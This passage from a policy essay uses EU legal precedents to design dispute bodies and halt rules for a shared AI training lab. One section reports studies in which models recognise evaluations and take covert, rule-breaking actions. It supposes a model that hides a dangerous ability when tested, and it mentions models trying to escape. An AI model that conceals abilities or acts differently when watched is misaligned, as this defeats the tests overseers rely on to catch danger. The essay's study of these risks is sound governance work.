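Francis Pym, the British foreign secretary, reasonably pointed out in reply that farm prices affected how much Britain paid, and that all ten governments had agreed to settle prices and the budget in parallel. The main dispute was whether the cost to Britain was a relevant reason to block a vote on prices. The 1966 text has no rule on relevance, so the seven governments applied their own.

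According to Commercial Motor's *Voting and vetoing*, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy had ten votes each at the time, Belgium, Greece and the Netherlands five, Denmark and Ireland three, and Luxembourg two. A qualified majority required 45 of the 63 votes, and the seven governments had exactly 45. The package would have failed if any one of them, even Luxembourg, had not voted for it.

Denmark and Greece no longer objected to the prices. They were defending the veto itself, which Walker said had been part of the Community's procedures when they and Britain joined. Ireland had also joined after 1966, and its three votes would have saved the British veto, but it agreed with France that Britain's reason had nothing to do with the substance.

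The cost to Britain was the same at both meetings, so the success of Britain's veto depended on how much its partners would tolerate. On 25 May the foreign ministers agreed on a basic refund of £490 million for 1982. According to Pym, the formula for the previous two years would have produced £580 million.

Soames wanted any government that invoked the compromise to say so at the start of the debate and defend its reasons to the others. That would have exposed a weak claim earlier, but the judges would still have been governments that wanted the decision to pass. A shared lab would have the same problem if its members voted on whether a halt was justified, because the largest investor in the training run would be one of the judges.

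### What the Court of Justice contributes

Britain was unlikely to overturn the 1982 vote in court. Walker himself told Parliament that the ministers had passed the prices legally, and Eurofound's *Luxembourg compromise* notes that the Court of Justice never recognised the arrangement.

Britain had more success a few years later in Case 68/86, about a ban on giving growth hormones to farm animals. Only Britain had opposed the plan before ministers discussed it in December 1985, when the chairman decided to put a revised text to a vote (Hansard (1985)). The Council adopted the directive by written vote on 31 December. Its rules of procedure allowed a written vote only if every member agreed to one, and Britain had not agreed.

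Britain asked the European Court of Justice to annul the directive, arguing that the Council had used the wrong treaty article and that the right legal basis would have required unanimity. It cited the Council's earlier practice as support. The Court rejected the argument in its judgment of 23 February 1988. In *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Mischo delivered on 22 February 1989*, Mischo (1989) summarises the reasoning that a mere practice of the Council cannot override treaty rules or create a binding precedent on the correct legal basis. By the same logic, a habit of postponing votes could not have given Britain a legal veto in 1982.

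But the Court did annul the directive, because the Council had broken its own rules on written votes. Britain gained very little from this, because the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 88/146/EEC* (1988), dated 7 March, imposed the ban again 13 days after the judgment. The Council could act so quickly because only the vote had been faulty, and it did not have to repeat the earlier stages.

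Opponents then challenged the new directive on its substance, in a case known as Fedesa. According to an adviser's opinion to the European Court of Justice, Britain argued that manufacturers and farmers were entitled to expect no ban without scientific evidence that the hormones were unsafe or ineffective. The Court upheld the ban in 1990, saying it could strike down a measure in this field only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim (European Court of Justice). The judges did not need to decide which scientists were right about the hormones.

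In March 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef because of "mad cow disease", and Britain sued. The European Court of Justice was similarly cautious in its *Judgment of the Court of 5 May 1998* (1998), upholding the ban because authorities may act on an uncertain health risk before its reality and seriousness are fully apparent. A lab's founding treaty could protect an honest but mistaken halt in the same way. But the judgment came more than two years after the ban. A ruling that slow could guide later decisions but would come too late to settle whether to resume a training run.

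### The order to stop logging in Białowieża

The Court can act much faster when waiting for a judgment would do lasting damage. Under Article 278 TFEU, a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the contested act, but the Court can suspend it or order other interim measures. The applicant has to show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the Court then weighs the interests on both sides.

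The Białowieża Forest, on Poland's border with Belarus, is one of Europe's last old-growth forests. In 2016 Poland approved a large increase in logging there, which it said would control an outbreak of bark beetles. The Commission argued that removing old and dead trees would destroy habitats protected by EU law. It sued Poland on 20 July 2017 and asked for interim measures in Case C-441/17 R. On 27 July, before Poland had replied, the Court's vice-president ordered it to stop most of the logging immediately.

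The first order, in July, was provisional. On 20 November, after hearing Poland, the Court confirmed the halt except for trees that threatened public safety. It reasoned that nobody could restore the old trees once they were felled, and that Poland had not shown that a pause of some months would do comparable harm. Because the Commission said that logging had continued after the July order, the Court also warned Poland that it would have to pay at least €100,000 a day for further breaches. The Court ruled against Poland in its final judgment on 17 April 2018.

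The Białowieża Forest case is the closest EU precedent for halting a training run, because the Court stopped the logging within seven days while the parties still disagreed about the science. It could decide the case partly because EU nature law had already settled who bore the burden of proof. Authorities may approve a project in a protected area only if they are certain it will not harm the site. Poland could not show that certainty, so the judges did not have to determine whether beetles or logging did more damage.

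A court therefore forces governments to follow agreed voting rules and can order a quick halt under a law that sets a clear standard, and the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage blatant abuse of a brake. But the Court has never ruled on whether a government's vital interest was real, and even an order within a week would be far too slow for a model that could copy itself in nine hours.

A shared lab could not count on having a court like this. EU governments have all accepted the Court of Justice's jurisdiction, whereas most international courts need each state's consent. In 1985 the United States announced that it would end its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, after Nicaragua sued it there. Fines would also need to be much larger than Poland's. Each idle day would cost nearly $700 million, so a host government would save far more by continuing to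 train than it would lose by paying €100,000.

### Why experts may disagree about a model

A claim about national interests is partly a political choice, but a government or engineer who halts AI training usually also makes a factual claim, such as that a model can design a pathogen or has tried to escape. Other people can check that claim, so it is harder to defend letting whoever calls the halt decide whether it was justified. A New Zealand minister knows best what New Zealanders will tolerate, but has no special knowledge of what a model in Texas can do.

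A halt can be justified even if the model turns out to be harmless, so a reviewer should ask whether stopping was reasonable given what the person who called the halt knew at the time.

Existing tests often cannot settle the factual question. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that many measure abilities far below those needed to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's published examples for chemical and biological weapons were designed to show whether a model remained in the company's "low" risk category. A model that fails such a test might still be far from able to help an amateur build a weapon. She wants a government project to develop "limit evals", which would test for abilities that could cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through the whole process of building a weapon. These would probably be expensive, and she accepts that reliable testing may not arrive in time. She argues that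 clear evidence that it won't should itself be a reason to pause.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models which were tests. Given a random example from a test and another from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

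A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI and other groups trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In 26 sets of tests, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

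Both experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so we can infer little from their percentages about the size of the problem now. People can also miss evidence they already have, as they did in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A small disagreement about a test can change the decision. Suppose two experts think there is a 1% chance that a model has an ability that would certainly lead to serious harm. They agree that a test would reveal it 80% of the time if the model did its best, and that the test never gives a false alarm. The test finds nothing. The first expert divides the chance that the ability exists but the test missed it by the total chance of a clean result:

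(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.2%

The second expert thinks the model would recognise the test half the time and hide the ability. The test would then reveal it only 40% of the time:

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99) ≈ 0.6%

Using the break-even probability of 0.5% from the earlier cost example, the first expert would resume training and the second would keep it stopped, even though they started with the same estimate and saw the same result. More tests of the same kind might not resolve their disagreement, because the second expert could doubt those for the same reason. They would need different evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in real use or an examination of its internal workings.

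### Which judge for which question

The two experts disagree about how likely the model is to be dangerous, which is a question of fact. A third person could accept the first expert's 0.2% and still want to stop because even that chance of catastrophe seems too high. That disagreement is about acceptable risk, and no further test can settle it. The lab could give the two questions to different bodies and leave disputes over money and procedure to a tribunal or court. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

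| Judge | What it can decide | What it should leave to others | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical panel** | What the model did, how likely harm is and whether a repair works | How much risk members should accept | Hours for a first view; days or weeks for a full report |
| **Board of governments** | How much risk is acceptable | What the test results mean | Days, or longer if members disagree |
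| **Arbitral tribunal** | Whether a member or contractor broke an agreement, and who pays | Whether the model is safe enough to restart | Weeks for an emergency order; months or years for a final award |
| **Court** | Whether people had the power to act, followed the procedure and gave their real reason | The technical and political merits of the halt | Days for an interim order at best; often years for a judgment |

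**A technical panel** would need to be independent of the people running the project. Hastings-Woodhouse's US-run project has a similar separation, with one team managing the risks and another estimating them. In a shared lab, the panel should give a range and explain any disagreement, because a single verdict of "safe" could hide the difference between a 0.2% risk and a 0.6% risk. It would also need people who had built different kinds of test, or its members might all make the same mistake. Suitable members could be hard to find, since many of the people best qualified to judge frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

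In a shared lab, the governments should decide before a run begins how much risk is acceptable, because they answer to the voters who would bear it. Hastings-Woodhouse gives this task to a board of technical experts, who could accept less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of other dangers. That may suit a project backed by one government.

If the board sets a limit of 0.5% and the panel reports a range of 0.2% to 0.6%, the lab needs a rule for handling the uncertainty. It could follow the nature law in the Białowieża case and allow training to resume only if the whole range lies below the limit. This would keep many harmless runs stopped, because a very uncertain panel would report a wide range. A rule that used the middle of the range, 0.4%, would let this run resume. The members should choose between these rules in advance, because once training is halted, each government will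 know which rule gives the result it wants.

Separating the two questions would also make it harder to disguise one as the other. A minister who thinks no risk is acceptable might attack a sound test, and a contractor that thinks a 1% risk is worth taking might call the model safe. If the panel has to publish its estimate to the members before the board votes, each government has to say whether it disputes the estimate or the limit.

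**An arbitral tribunal** is a panel, usually of three members, that the parties to a dispute help to choose. It could decide whether the contractor had ignored a valid halt or whether a member owed money for breaking the treaty. Some can act fairly quickly. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally has 15 days to issue an order after receiving the file. But a tribunal should not make members pay for every mistaken halt, because a government that risked a $5 billion bill for a week's false alarm would probably never call a halt. Compensation should apply only to proven bad faith.

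Governments may also disagree about which body should hear a case. The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan sends technical differences to a neutral expert and legal disputes to a court of arbitration. In 2016, India asked for the expert and Pakistan for the court in a dispute over two hydroelectric projects. The World Bank, which helps to appoint both, paused the process for years before letting both proceedings go ahead in parallel in 2022. A lab's treaty should name one official who can assign a case within hours, and the training run should stay stopped in the meantime.

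A court would be most useful after the immediate danger had passed. It could check whether an authorised person had called the halt, whether every member had received the evidence it was entitled to, and whether the board had counted the votes correctly. It could also use the lab's sealed record to apply the test for misuse of powers. If messages showed that a government had called a halt to win a trade concession, the judges could find misuse without understanding the model.

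If a court annulled a halt, the lab could resume training from its saved state, although the board might order a new halt within days, as the Council did when it readopted its hormone ban. But if the court annulled a refusal to halt only after the training run had ended, the model would already exist. The treaty should therefore let the court order an interim halt when a member challenges a refusal, and require the lab to keep the finished model out of use until the case ends.
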